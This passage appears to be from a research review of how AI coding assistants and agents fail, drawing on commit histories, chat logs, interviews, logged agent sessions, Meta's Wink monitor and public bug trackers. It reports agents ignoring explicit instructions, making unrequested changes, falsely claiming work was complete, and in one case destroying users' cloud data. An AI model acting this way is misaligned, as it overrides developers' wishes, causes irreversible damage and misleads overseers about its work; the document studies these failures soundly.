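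Failures are counted per exchange, so one persistent problem can add several to the total. In another conversation, ChatGPT called `getElement` on a type of object that has no such function. The developer reported the error and ChatGPT acknowledged it, but its next suggestions had similar problems. A few exchanges later, it went back to a version with the original error. If the developer had given up after the first error, the conversation would have added only one failure.

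Tufano and colleagues also checked samples of the conversations their filters had excluded. They read 30 that contained an apology but were longer than 19 exchanges, and found 128 failures in 21 of them. They read another 30 that were of acceptable length but contained no apology, and found failures in only two. Every failure in both samples fitted a type already on the list, which is good evidence that the filters hadn't left out a common type of failure.

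The check is less reassuring about the percentages. The 21 long conversations averaged six failures each, while those in the main sample averaged only about one and a half genuine exchanges, so including the long ones could have changed the percentages considerably, particularly if long conversations go wrong in different ways. Two of the 30 conversations without an apology also contained failures, and the last round of filtering removed 3,610 conversations. If even half of those were like the 30, the team missed about 120 conversations with failures.

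Developers often get a mistake corrected without complaining about it. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, studied 587,568 coding conversations from a public ChatGPT service, whether or not they contained an apology. They took 383 cases in which one answer contained a syntax error and the next did not, and read the developer's message in between. Only 23% of these messages pointed out a mistake and asked for a fix. Other developers asked a leading question, added an instruction or requested the complete program. In addition, 81% of the conversations had only one exchange, so the developer never replied to the answer.

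The same researchers ran automatic code checkers on ChatGPT's first answers and found problems much more often than a count of complaints would show. In Python, 30.8% of the snippets used a variable they did not define. Some of those snippets probably worked anyway, because people often ask for a fragment to paste into a program that already defines the variable.

### Interviews

The third source is a set of interviews with 20 practitioners and researchers who use AI coding tools. Two members of the team independently marked transcript passages that described a problem with AI-written code. Between them, they marked 269 different passages. After settling their disagreements, they kept 185, or 4 to 16 per interview.

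Interviewees can describe private projects and mistakes they fixed without telling anyone, which a search of GitHub won't find. Sixteen of the 20 said they had at some point given up completely on an AI-produced solution because they could not make it work. Such a failure can take up a developer's afternoon and leave nothing in the project's history. But people remember some problems better than others, and the interviewers prompted them with the top-level categories from the commits and chats. A person asked about slow code will probably think of an example, even if slow code is only a minor nuisance.

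The interviews added 11 types of failure to the list, five of them related to testing. Interviewees described AI-written tests that covered unrealistic situations or left out the cases that mattered, and one said the tests got much worse as the code became more complex. Testing problems came up in only two of the 230 commits.

### The combined figures

Together, the three sources gave the following distribution.

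| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 38.8% | A program sorts a list in the wrong order |
| Build, compilation and static errors | 25.2% | Code calls a function that does not exist |
| Maintainability and readability | 11.8% | The same code appears in two places |
| User interface | about 6% | A page displays incorrectly |
| Configuration and infrastructure | 6.1% | A required library is missing |
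| Performance | 4.2% | A tool scans far more files than it needs |
| Testing | 4.0% | A test expects the wrong result |
| Documentation | 3.6% | Instructions are misleading |

The user-interface figure is the remainder after subtracting the other seven. Some numbers differ slightly between the paper's text and its chart. Build errors are 25.2% in one and 24.8% in the other, non-existing functions and attributes number 69 or 68, and configuration problems 51 or 49. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion. The counts by source below come from the chart.

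No single kind of failure dominates the functional correctness category. The chart shows 77 instances of mishandled data, 73 of misused functions from existing libraries, 71 of wrong algorithms, 65 of faulty conditions and similar local errors, and 49 of missing or incomplete features. In one of the chats about features, a developer asked for `Yield` methods in an F# program, and ChatGPT wrote them correctly. When the developer then asked it to support more types of data, ChatGPT added the new types but dropped the `Yield` methods. A test with a single request would have missed this failure, because the first answer was correct.

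Neither the eight categories nor the types in the chart include security weaknesses, probably because developers seldom notice them while using a program.

The combined shares depend heavily on how much material each source supplied. Of the 868 genuine items, 453 are chat exchanges, so complaints to ChatGPT affect the totals more than the commits and interviews combined. Build errors appear in 25% of the commits and 29% of the exchanges but only 7% of the interview passages. If the team had interviewed 200 people instead of 20 and heard the same mix of problems, the overall share of build errors would have fallen by nearly half, even though the assistants had made the same mistakes.

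### The same failure in different sources

The next table lists the sources separately, which is more informative. For each source, it gives the number of items with each label and, in brackets, the percentage of its items.

| Type of failure | Commits (of 230) | Chat exchanges (of 453) | Interview passages (of 185) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithm | 7 (3.0%) | 54 (11.9%) | 10 (5.4%) |
| Non-existing function or attribute | 15 (6.5%) | 47 (10.4%) | 6 (3.2%) |
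| Missing edge case | 13 (5.7%) | 25 (5.5%) | 6 (3.2%) |
| Broken statement structure | 17 (7.4%) | 17 (3.8%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Inadequate error handling | 12 (5.2%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Wrong repository or build-service settings | 14 (6.1%) | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Duplicated or unneeded code | 7 (3.0%) | 9 (2.0%) | 10 (5.4%) |
| Any documentation problem | 10 (4.3%) | 4 (0.9%) | 15 (8.1%) |

Wrong algorithms are about four times as common in the chats as in the commits. Tufano and colleagues explain the low number in commits by saying that few people would commit a program that obviously doesn't work. A chat contains the first draft, which the developer often tries out straight away. In one conversation, a developer wanted to restore the marks that show which syllable of a word is stressed. ChatGPT's program treated the marks as punctuation and split the words apart. When the developer complained,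 ChatGPT adjusted the spacing, then the punctuation, then the word matching, but never changed the basic approach.

Inadequate error handling shows the opposite pattern and is rare in chats. A program with this fault works normally until a file is missing or a connection drops, and by then the chat is usually over. Wrong repository settings are also rare in chats, presumably because a developer who asks ChatGPT for a function has no reason to discuss how the project is built and published.

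Missing edge cases make up nearly the same share of commits and chats. Developers find some as soon as they try the code on real data, and others only after it has been in use for a while. Non-existing functions make up a smaller share of commits (6.5%) than of chats (10.4%), as one would expect if developers catch most of them before committing. The difference could also be chance, because the samples are small and several exchanges can come from one conversation.

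Timing doesn't explain why broken syntax accounts for about twice as large a share of commits as of chats. It is among the easiest failures to notice, so it should be rarer in commits. The difference may come partly from the tools. All the chats are with ChatGPT, while developers blame Copilot in many of the commits, and Copilot can put code directly into the file a developer is editing. Small syntax errors are also easy to describe in a commit message. One developer wrote "fixing syntax issues from using gemini" after Google's model had written `__global` instead of `__global__`. Someone who replaces a whole algorithm might well describe the new one without mentioning that an AI wrote the old one.

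Comments inside code show yet another mix of problems. In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments that mention an AI model. In 81 of the 6,540 comments they found, the programmer also admitted a shortcoming, using a word such as "TODO" or "FIXME" that marks unfinished work. The shortcomings concerned code design in 33 comments, unfinished requirements in 17, testing in 17, defects in 11 and documentation in 3.

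Testing therefore accounts for 21% of these comments but less than 1% of the fix commits. A "TODO" comment marks work that a developer has put off, as is easy to do with testing, while a fix commit marks finished work. Only some of the 81 comments report failures. Al Mujahid and Imran judged that in 22 the developer blames the AI tool for a problem, in 34 the developer doubts code that may turn out to be fine, and in 19 the developer describes the tool as helping to fix an existing problem.

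### Why 12% and 95% can both be right

Maintainability and readability problems make up 11.8% of the instances that Tufano and colleagues labelled, but they come up in 95% of their interviews. The first figure is a share of recorded failures, while the second is a share of the people interviewed and counts anyone who mentioned such a problem even once.

A topic's share of interviews can be very different from its share of passages. Performance came up in 13 of the 20 interviews (65%), but only 13 passages, or 7% of the total, were about it, evidently one from each of those interviews. If all 20 interviewees had mentioned performance once, it would have made up only about 11% of the passages.

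Maintainability problems are also less likely than most to leave a record in a commit or chat. In one conversation, a developer noticed that ChatGPT had rebuilt a component that already existed elsewhere in the project. The duplicate worked, so a developer in a hurry could have left it there for years. Half of the interviewees described duplicated code as a persistent problem, so the 11.8% may well be too low. The interviews can't be used to estimate by how much, because the 95% measures how many people have had the problem, not how often.

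### How consistent the labels are

Deciding whether an item was a genuine AI mistake was fairly easy, and the two labellers reached a kappa of 0.76 for commits and 0.70 for chat exchanges. Choosing the type of mistake was much harder. The next table shows how often they agreed on the type before discussion. For commits, it includes only items that both labellers had given at least one label.

| Agreement | Commits | Chats | Interviews |
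|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same labels | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| At least one specific type in common | 44% | 47% | 57% |
| At least the same top-level category | 65% | 76% | 81% |

These figures are lower than the 77% rate of identical labels that Tambon and colleagues reported, but the labelling tasks differed. Tambon's students chose from about ten types, while the labellers here had dozens, could give an item several labels and were still adding to the list. Two other people reviewed each disagreement. For the commits, they accepted one labeller's answer in 84% of cases, combined the proposed labels in 4%, and introduced a new or more precise label in the rest.

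Even so, two careful readers initially disagreed on the top-level category for about a third of the commits. Different labellers could easily have reversed small differences between types, such as 13 missing edge cases against 15 non-existing functions. Labelling is much less likely to explain a difference as large as 3.0% against 11.9% for wrong algorithms.

The list of failure types is probably close to complete for this kind of material, because new types became rarer as the team read more. They found one new type for every six commits in the first batch, one for every 88 exchanges in the second batch of chats, and one for every 221 answers in the interviews. The list could still lack types that developers seldom notice or talk about.

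### Causes

For the chats and interviews, Tufano and colleagues also noted the cause of a failure when it was clear. They attributed 116 failures to the model and 70 to the developer's request.

The most frequent causes on the model's side included losing track of a long conversation (28 cases), making up library functions (27) and ignoring instructions (24). In one of the long conversations, a developer asked ChatGPT to write tests for a file it had written earlier. ChatGPT replied that it would have to make assumptions because it did not have the file's details, and then wrote wrong and incomplete tests.

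Developers left out a requirement in 43 requests, were ambiguous in 24 and gave a wrong instruction in 3. All 20 interviewees admitted that their own requests had caused some of their problems.

The team could name a cause for only a minority of the failures, and some causes are easier to recognise than others, so we can't conclude that developers cause 38% of failures (70 out of 186). When a wrong answer follows a vague request, the labeller has an obvious explanation. When a clear request leads to a wrong algorithm, the model is at fault, but the conversation rarely shows why it used that algorithm. Similarly, the labellers identified made-up library functions as the cause in 27 cases, but the chats and interviews contain 53 failures involving a non-existent function or attribute. In many of those, the labellers apparently could not tell why the model had used the name.

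Some of these causes are also specific to a way of working that is becoming less common, in which developers copy code out of ChatGPT. They have to run the code, bring back the error message and explain what went wrong, and the chat records each step. In the project that Leith followed, Claude ran the tests and read the errors itself. Only 1.8% of the developer's instructions reported a failure, against 24% in the editor chats that Leith used for comparison, and the developer never pasted in an error log.

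## Failures visible in logged sessions with coding agents

Logging tools can save a developer's whole conversation with a coding agent, often including the commands the agent ran. Some developers publish these logs alongside their code. Tang and colleagues searched such logs for pushback, meaning moments when the developer corrected the agent or complained about its work. They covered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026.

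Most of the sessions (14,789) came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories into a project's files. The other 5,785 came from the first release of SWE-chat, which collects sessions that developers logged with a tool from the company Entire. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the other 8,300 or so in a terminal, where the developer types instructions to an agent such as Claude Code.

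### From a log to a list of failures

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3. For each failure, it wrote a short record of what the developer wanted, what the agent did and how the developer responded, with quotations from the log. The model was told to record only failures that the developer objected to in the conversation.

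It didn't always follow them, and many of its 29,896 records described failures that their quotations did not support. Tang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 check every record against its quotations in a second pass, which kept 16,118 (53.9%).

About 39% of the rejected records were criticisms of something the agent did that the developer had not objected to, such as taking an extra step. Another 36% were claims that the agent had not done work that could have happened outside the log. Many tools show file edits and command output separately from the chat, so an exported log may contain only the agent's statement that it changed a file. Some of these records may well have described real failures, but nobody could tell from the log.

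Two people then read 200 of the surviving records and judged 93% of them genuine. The team also tried a second pass with simpler instructions, which kept 74% of a sample instead of 56%. They read 30 of the additional records and found 27 false, so the stricter version was discarding few genuine records.

The 93% precision figure covers only the failures that the software found. To estimate how many it missed, two people read 30 complete sessions and rated the software's coverage of each from 0 to 2, giving an average of 1.77. Claude Opus 4.8 also ran the same steps on 500 sessions and found 362 failures, compared with 340 for GPT-5.4. The software probably finds most of the complaints in a log, but these checks don't measure how often developers complain.

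Finally, GPT-5.4 labelled each recorded failure, which Tang and colleagues call an episode. On a test sample of 100 episodes, its labels exactly matched the ones people had settled on for the type of failure in 84% of cases, for the cause in 72% and for the severity of the damage in 64%.

### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven types, apart from 0.3% that fitted none of them.

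| Type | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.3% | Developer asked for a minimal change to one database column; agent built a full migration process |
| Misread intent | 27.0% | Developer asked for pages of results; agent built endless scrolling |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.6% | Agent declared a feature complete; it failed because a database column was missing |
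| Faulty implementation | 17.8% | Agent wrote a test that expected the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | Agent blamed old settings for errors that came from the current code |
| Overreach | 10.2% | Developer asked why a slide was in landscape format; agent changed the format |
| Execution error | 2.9% | Agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's terminal did not accept |

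The shares add up to about 130% because 30% of the episodes have more than one label. The slide episode, for example, is labeled both overreach and misread intent. Dividing by the total number of labels instead of episodes would make the shares add up to 100% and put constraint violations at 29%.

Some types of failure often occur together. In 28% of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. Typically, it said it had met a requirement when it had not.

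Only one of the seven types, faulty implementation, is mainly about bugs in the code. The three most common types concern how the agent dealt with the developer's wishes or described its own work. By contrast, functional errors were the largest group in the fixes and chats that Tufano and colleagues studied, but they were looking for faults in code. Tang and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent writes perfect code after the developer has told it to wait for approval, a case that would not appear in Tufano and colleagues' study.

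GPT-5.4 attributed 74% of constraint violations, the most common type of failure, to "instruction-following failure", a label it used when an agent ignored a clear instruction and the log showed no more specific reason. That label mostly restates the symptom, so it is less informative than the labels for wrong diagnoses. In 41% of wrong diagnoses, the agent had acted before it looked closely enough at the project, much like the agents that Zhao, Li and colleagues found acting on unchecked assumptions in test tasks.

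### What the failures cost

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Most of the rest caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. In one of the 11, a developer wanted to let users log in without a password. The agent changed the cloud settings in a way that destroyed existing users' data, then proposed further changes that would have deleted the user accounts again.

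Among episodes that caused damage, 39% of those on the command line affected the wider project or an outside system, compared with 14% of those in editors. Command-line agents more often publish software, change a project's history or call outside services, so they have more chances to cause this kind of damage.

The severity figures are the least reliable in the study. GPT-5.4 chose "effort or trust only" for about nine in ten episodes. If it did the same in the test sample of 100, where 36 of its severity labels were wrong, people must have disagreed with at least 26 of those choices. Claude Opus 4.8 also differed from GPT-5.4 mainly over whether an episode had only wasted effort or had caused minor damage. The true share of "effort or trust only" episodes could therefore be well below 90.5%. Both models labelled less than 2% of episodes as severe damage, but 1% of the full set would be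 about 160 episodes, not the 11 reported.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91.5% of the failures with a visible resolution required pushback from the developer. This figure is high largely because of how they counted. If an agent notices its own mistake before the developer does, the developer has nothing to object to, so the episode usually never enters the data. Only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution. In the rest, the log doesn't show whether anyone fixed the problem, perhaps because developers who get a working answer usually move on to the next task.

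### Editors and the command line

Faulty implementation accounts for a larger share of episodes in editor sessions (22.9%) than on the command line (8.5%), while constraint violations account for a smaller share (32.3% compared with 49.5%). Tang and colleagues' overall percentages imply that about 65% of the episodes came from editor sessions. The next table uses that figure to give approximate rates per session.

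| Measure | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes per 100 user turns | 13.2 | 5.1 |
| All episodes per 100 sessions | 85 | 68 |
| Constraint violations per 100 user turns | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Constraint violations per 100 sessions | 28 | 34 |
| Faulty implementations per 100 user turns | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Faulty implementations per 100 sessions | 20 | 6 |

Faulty implementations are more common in editors by every measure. Constraint violations are more common in editors per turn but more common on the command line per session. Command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user turns against three in editors, and the longest 5% have at least 59 turns against 25. In a longer session, the developer has more opportunities to object and the agent has more instructions to forget or ignore. The rate per turn measures how often a message leads to trouble, but someone planning a day's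 work in sessions would probably care more about the rate per session.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the interface. The editor sessions were mostly with Cursor, as far as the logs identify the agent, while most of the command-line sessions were with Claude Code. The command-line sessions also came mostly later in the period, when models were better, and developers tend to hand over broader tasks on the command line. Most of the command-line logs came from SWE-chat, whose users may differ from SpecStory's.

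Tang and colleagues could check only the last of these. Within SpecStory alone, faulty implementation made up 22.9% of editor episodes and 11.7% of command-line episodes, while constraint violations made up 32.3% of editor episodes and 44.8% of command-line episodes. These differences are in the same direction as in the combined data but about a quarter smaller, so part of the original gap came from combining two collections.

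Working in an editor may also change which failures developers mention. A developer who watches the code change on screen is more likely to notice a bug, but can also fix it without telling the agent. To separate these effects from the agent's own performance, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks in both settings, randomly assign developers to the settings, and inspect the finished code as well as the conversation.

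### A growing share of a smaller total

Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting each made up a growing share of failures even as the overall failure rate fell. A type of failure can become less frequent while its share rises. In a hypothetical case, if total failures fell from 100 to 50 per 1,000 sessions and constraint violations fell from 20 to 15, the share of failures that were constraint violations would rise from 20% to 30%.

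| | First month | Later month |
|---|---|---|
| User turns | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All failures | 100 | 50 |
| Constraint violations | 30 | 20 |
| Constraint violations as a share of failures | 30% | 40% |
| Constraint violations per 100 turns | 3 | 2 |

Constraint violations fell by a third, but all other failures fell from 70 to 30, so violations now make up a larger share of failures. The rate of each failure type equals its share multiplied by the overall failure rate. When the overall rate halves, as it does here, a type's share has to more than double for developers to encounter that failure more often.

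In the real data, the fitted line for the overall rate falls by 0.000264 failures per turn each day, or about 12 per 100 turns between February 2025 and April 2026. That is a steep drop, given averages of 13 per 100 turns in editors and 5 on the command line. Some of it probably came from the growing proportion of command-line sessions. But if every developer had switched from an editor to the command line and neither average had changed, the overall rate would have fallen by only about 8 per 100 turns. The rest of the drop suggests that failures, or at least complaints about them, also became rarer within one or both settings.

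The growth in the share of constraint violations is fairly well established, because it was statistically significant in editors and on the command line separately. The share of inaccurate self-reporting also grew in both, but neither increase was significant by itself. Its rise in the combined data may be partly due to the same shift towards the command line, where it makes up 26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in editors.

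### Counting prompts instead of episodes

The same logs can produce much higher figures. Baumann and colleagues found that developers pushed back in about 46% of their prompts to Claude Code and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. Tang and colleagues found only about 5 failures per 100 command-line turns. Yet most of their command-line sessions came from SWE-chat's first release, where the pushback rate was already 41%.

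The two teams counted different things. For SWE-chat, a small language model, Qwen 3.5-9B, classified each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or ordinary progress, so three prompts about the same bug count as three instances of pushback. Tang and colleagues would normally combine those prompts into one episode, and they recorded an episode only if the problem had materially held up the developer's work.

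SWE-chat's definition of a correction also includes changes of mind, where the agent may have done exactly what the developer first asked. The instructions to the model give as examples "actually, let's do X instead" and a developer who decides to skip the tests after all. By contrast, a labelling guide in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents during training, counts a change of mind as neutral. In one of its examples, an agent builds a login page with a "remember me" option, as requested, and the user then asks for automatic login instead. The guide counts an error message pasted in without comment as negative, because the message shows that the agent's code failed.

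Mistakes by the labelling model add further uncertainty. On 100 test prompts, Qwen correctly judged whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time, and was right 67% of the time when it also had to choose the kind of pushback. Two people labelling prompts independently agreed on the yes-or-no question 94% of the time, so ambiguous prompts don't explain most of Qwen's errors. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better, at 83%, but would have cost much more because the model had to read the whole preceding conversation for every prompt. A later section explains how to correct a percentage for such errors.

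Pushback is a better measure of how much steering an agent needs than of how often it fails. Prompts about the visible parts of a program, such as page layout, had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%. Developers can see at once that a page looks wrong, and they often discover what they want only after seeing a first version.

Severity thresholds make just as much difference. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Tang and colleagues' figures work out to about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions. This category covers any false claim that a developer challenged, such as saying that a button works when it doesn't, and one session can contain several episodes.

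### Failures that nobody has to complain about

A company that runs its own coding agent can look for failures in all its logs, whether or not anyone complained. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) draws on a random sample of 42,920 trajectories from five weeks of ordinary use at Meta. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's conversation with a developer, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results.

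The team read hundreds of trajectories that developers had marked with a "Dislike" button and listed common misbehaviours. They then used a language model to search the random sample for four of these misbehaviours, and found at least one in 29.2% of its trajectories.

| Misbehaviour | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated failures in using tools | 14.0% |
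| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

These rates depend on the accuracy of the labelling model. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of its detections to be correct, so up to a fifth could be false alarms. The model presumably also missed some real cases.

The logged sessions differ most from the complaint-based figures on tool failures. In Tang and colleagues' data, constraint violations outnumber execution errors by 13 to 1, while at Meta ignored instructions and tool failures are almost equally common. When an agent wastes some time getting a command wrong three times before finding the right one, the developer may not be watching and has little reason to mention it. Meta's agents may also make more of these errors because they have access to more than a thousand internal tools, many of them unfamiliar to a model trained mostly on public code.

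The categories don't match exactly either. Meta's "did not follow instructions" category includes answers that miss what the developer meant, which Tang and colleagues list separately as misread intent. Meta's list also has no category for code that does the wrong thing, so a trajectory counts as free of misbehaviour if the agent obeys every instruction and uses its tools correctly but writes a faulty calculation.

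Nanda and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ignored instructions were less common with Opus (13.2% of trajectories against 18.7%), and so were unrequested changes (5.2% against 6.6%). Loops were more common with Opus (3.6% against 2.2%), and tool failures were about equally common with both. Both models are now old, and developers may have used them for different tasks.

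The study was designed to test a system, also called Wink, that monitors an agent and sends it a correction when it misbehaves. In one experiment, the corrections reduced the proportion of checks that detected misbehaviour from 18.6% to 15.1%, a relative fall of nearly a fifth. In a separate 15-day trial, the number of times engineers stepped in per session fell by only 4.2%. One explanation is that engineers had already been ignoring much of the misbehaviour. Another is that the corrections sometimes made the agent stop and ask the developer a question, as Nanda and colleagues observed.

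### What the logs miss

Even a complete conversation log leaves out corrections that the developer makes in the editor without telling the agent. To estimate how much of agents' work developers discard, SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) compared agents' edits with the code that developers finally saved, and found that people had deleted 29.8% of the lines agents wrote. In a hand check of 100 of these deletions, the code did not reappear in any form in 92.

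Many of those lines were not failures. A developer might delete a temporary script that had done its job, or drop a feature after trying it. Other lines were probably faulty, but nobody told the agent.

Users often stay silent about failures in general chats too. Potts and Sudhof classed 79% of failures as invisible, but many of those were in conversations with only one user message. In conversations with more than one, 50% of failures were invisible. That is probably the better figure to compare with coding sessions, which usually have several turns.

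Mistakes in what an agent says may be even easier to miss than mistakes in its code. Leith checked the statements Claude made during the development of one program against the program itself. They were 94% accurate when Claude reported or verified a fact, but only 79% accurate when it proposed a change to the design. Between a fifth and a quarter of Claude's responses contained at least one factual error, but the developer reported a failure in fewer than 2% of instructions. The developer may have corrected some errors in other ways, and many were perhaps too minor to matter. Still, a count of the developer's complaints would have made Claude look much more accurate than it was.

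Developers sometimes fix a failure without complaining about it, and this could change the order of Tang and colleagues' list. Constraint violations are 2.2 times as common as faulty implementations in their data. If developers were more than 2.2 times as likely to complain about a constraint violation as about a faulty implementation, faulty implementations would actually be more common. In editors, where fixing a line by hand is easiest, a ratio above 1.4 would be enough to reverse the order. On the command line, it would have to be nearly 6. Nobody has measured this ratio, but 1.4 is easy to believe and 6 is much less so, so the ranking is considerably more reliable for command-line sessions.

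Whole sessions can be missing too. Entire's tool publishes a log only when the developer saves some code, so if a session goes so badly that the developer discards everything, its log is never published. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of each logged session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73. They calculated that if 20% of all sessions, logged and unlogged, had been abandoned without a log and deserved a score of zero, the true average would be 59.

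The developers in these logs are also unusual because they installed a new logging tool, worked on public projects and agreed to let strangers read their conversations. SWE-chat's September 2026 release has 589 users, and about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own project. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, uses a much larger sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026, with 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions, but it analyzes computing workloads and does not catalogue failures.

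People who volunteer for logging may complain more than most. The most common type of user in SWE-chat is the "expert nitpicker", Baumann and colleagues' term for someone who knows exactly what they want and corrects the agent until they get it. A beginner might accept the same work without objecting. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a failure, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of containing one, compared with 34% after a session without. Differences between developers could explain part of this gap, since some are probably quicker to object, though some projects are probably also harder for agents.

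Meta's random sample avoids volunteer bias because it includes developers who would never have published their logs. But it covers only one company, and outsiders cannot read the trajectories to check the labels.

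## Bug reports about the coding tools themselves

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each keep a public issue tracker on GitHub for their command-line coding agent, where anyone can report what they think is a bug. GitHub calls each report an issue, and the company's staff can label it, reply to it and close it.

A coding tool's tracker covers the whole product, which includes both the language model and the ordinary software that logs users in, passes their requests to the model, runs commands, edits files and displays the results. OpenAI's *Open Source* page directs bug reports and feature requests about all parts of Codex to a single tracker, so a complaint about a wrong calculation in code the agent wrote can appear next to one about a broken arrow key.

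Some problems are easier to report than others. OpenAI's form for Codex bugs asks for steps that reproduce the problem, which a developer who can't log in can easily supply. The steps are harder to supply when an agent ignores an instruction, because it may follow the same instruction the next time.

### What users report

Zhang and colleagues took their 3,864 bug reports from the three companies' trackers, using only issues closed by December 12, 2025. They labelled each report by type of bug, root cause, symptom and the part of the tool where the problem arose.

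| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 67.0% | Codex displayed a code change as text instead of applying it |
| Usability and interface | 17.9% | Gemini CLI cut long output short instead of letting the user scroll |
| Compatibility | 7.6% | Claude Code failed with an unsupported version of Node.js, the software it ran on |
| Performance | 5.9% | Claude Code ran out of memory and crashed |
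| Security | 1.7% | Claude Code's setup instructions encouraged users to run risky commands with administrator rights |

A functional bug here is any failure of a core feature, whatever the cause. This is much broader than the functional errors in Tufano and colleagues' study, which were faults in code that an AI tool had written. The security type covers weaknesses in the tool and dangerous actions by the agent, but not vulnerable code that the agent writes for a project. Security accounts for 1.7% of the reports by type, 3.3% by symptom and 4.1% by root cause. The root-cause figure is higher partly because it includes cases where the tool lacked permission to do its work.

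The root causes are mostly ordinary software problems.

| Root cause | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Integration errors | 21.4% | A server rejects a request because a login key has expired |
| Configuration and setup | 15.9% | The tool looks for a file in the wrong folder |
| User interaction | 11.1% | The tool ignores a keyboard shortcut |
| Platform compatibility | 10.5% | A command works on one operating system but not on another |
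| Model behaviour | 10.0% | The model does not follow an explicit instruction |
| Five other causes | about 31% | The tool loses a saved session or mishandles a file |

Model behaviour accounts for 385 reports. The model did not follow instructions in 145 of them (3.8% of all reports), gave incorrect output in 122 (about 3%) and referred to features that did not exist in 22 (0.6%). The other 96 have little to do with code quality. In 80, the tool was wrong about which models or subscription features the user had, and in 16 a content filter interfered.

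### Why these are not failure rates

The percentages describe only the issues that Zhang and colleagues carefully selected for study, about one in seven of the 26,675 that users reported in the three trackers.

| Tool | All issues | Closed and labelled as bugs | Studied | Traced to model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 14,804 | 3,536 | 2,343 | 159 (6.8%) |
| Codex | 3,883 | 1,897 | 1,192 | 183 (15.4%) |
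| Gemini CLI | 7,988 | 618 | 329 | 43 (13.1%) |

The first filter removed issues that were still open or had no bug label. Zhang and colleagues wanted closed issues because those should contain enough discussion to show what went wrong. But a complaint that the model misunderstands requests could stay open for a long time because, unlike a crash, it has no clear point at which it is fixed.

In the second cut, two people read the remaining reports and removed duplicates, tests, reports about abandoned features, and problems users had caused themselves. They agreed well on what to keep (kappa = 0.82).

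Removing duplicates turns a count of reports into a count of distinct bugs. Suppose a tracker has 100 reports: 60 about one login failure, 30 about 30 unrelated bugs, and 10 from developers whose instructions the model ignored. Model behaviour makes up 10% of the reports. Merging the login reports into one raises that share to 10 of 41, or 24%. Merging the ten reports of ignored instructions as well, as one known problem, lowers it to 1 of 32, or 3%. It is much harder to tell whether two ignored instructions are the same bug than whether two people have the same login failure.

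Removing duplicate reports helps a company count the different problems it needs to fix, but the list then no longer shows how many people each problem affected. OpenAI prevents some duplicate Codex reports by asking users, on its form, to add a thumbs-up to an existing report instead of writing a new one.

Zhang and colleagues did not count an inaccurate answer as a bug in itself, because models are unstable by nature. It could count as a functional bug if the tool consistently gave wrong output or misread instructions when users asked for the same thing in different words. An agent that calls `find_path_to_glob` once and never again would not qualify, and neither would most of the failures in the chats and session logs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 10% for model behaviour is low partly because developers report problems that stop their work, but tolerate or correct poor output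 that doesn't.

Finally, a tracker doesn't record the tasks that went well, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of tasks fail.

### Comparing the three tools

Model behaviour is the second most common root cause for Codex and the eighth for Claude Code. This difference alone does not show that OpenAI's models misbehaved about twice as often as Anthropic's.

The gap could easily come from triage, the labelling, merging and closing of reports. If Zhang and colleagues' sample had contained 237 more reports of model behaviour in Claude Code, Claude Code's share would have matched Codex's. That is about 2% of the 11,268 Claude Code issues removed in their first cut. Gemini CLI would have needed nine more reports to match Codex.

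Labelling can cause this. OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, a set of instructions for an AI that sorts new Codex issues, allows three basic types: bug, enhancement and documentation. The AI must choose "bug" if unsure, and can add "model-behavior" as an extra tag. A complaint about the model would therefore normally count as a bug and pass the first filter. If another company gave such complaints a separate label instead of "bug", they would be left out of the sample. These instructions date from about April 2026, however, and OpenAI may have sorted issues differently in 2025.

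The companies also close reports in different ways. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) covers reports from developers with visual impairments and others who had trouble reading the tools' output.

| Accessibility reports | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 87% | 33.8% |
| Closed by a bot | 73.8% | none |
| Marked "completed", among those closed | 11.3% | 66.7% |

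Half of the bot closures for Claude Code came more than 29 days after the report, which suggests that the bot closes reports when discussion stops. A closed Claude Code report may mean only that nobody replied, whereas a person has closed any Codex report marked closed. These figures cover one subject, run to June 2026 and include only 71 Codex reports, so the trackers may have worked differently for the bugs that Zhang and colleagues read.

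Automatic closing would probably have raised Claude Code's share for model behaviour, because it also closes complaints that nobody knows how to fix. The low figure therefore probably has another explanation, such as labelling, the removal of duplicates, or models that actually behaved better. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish between these.

### The model or the software around it

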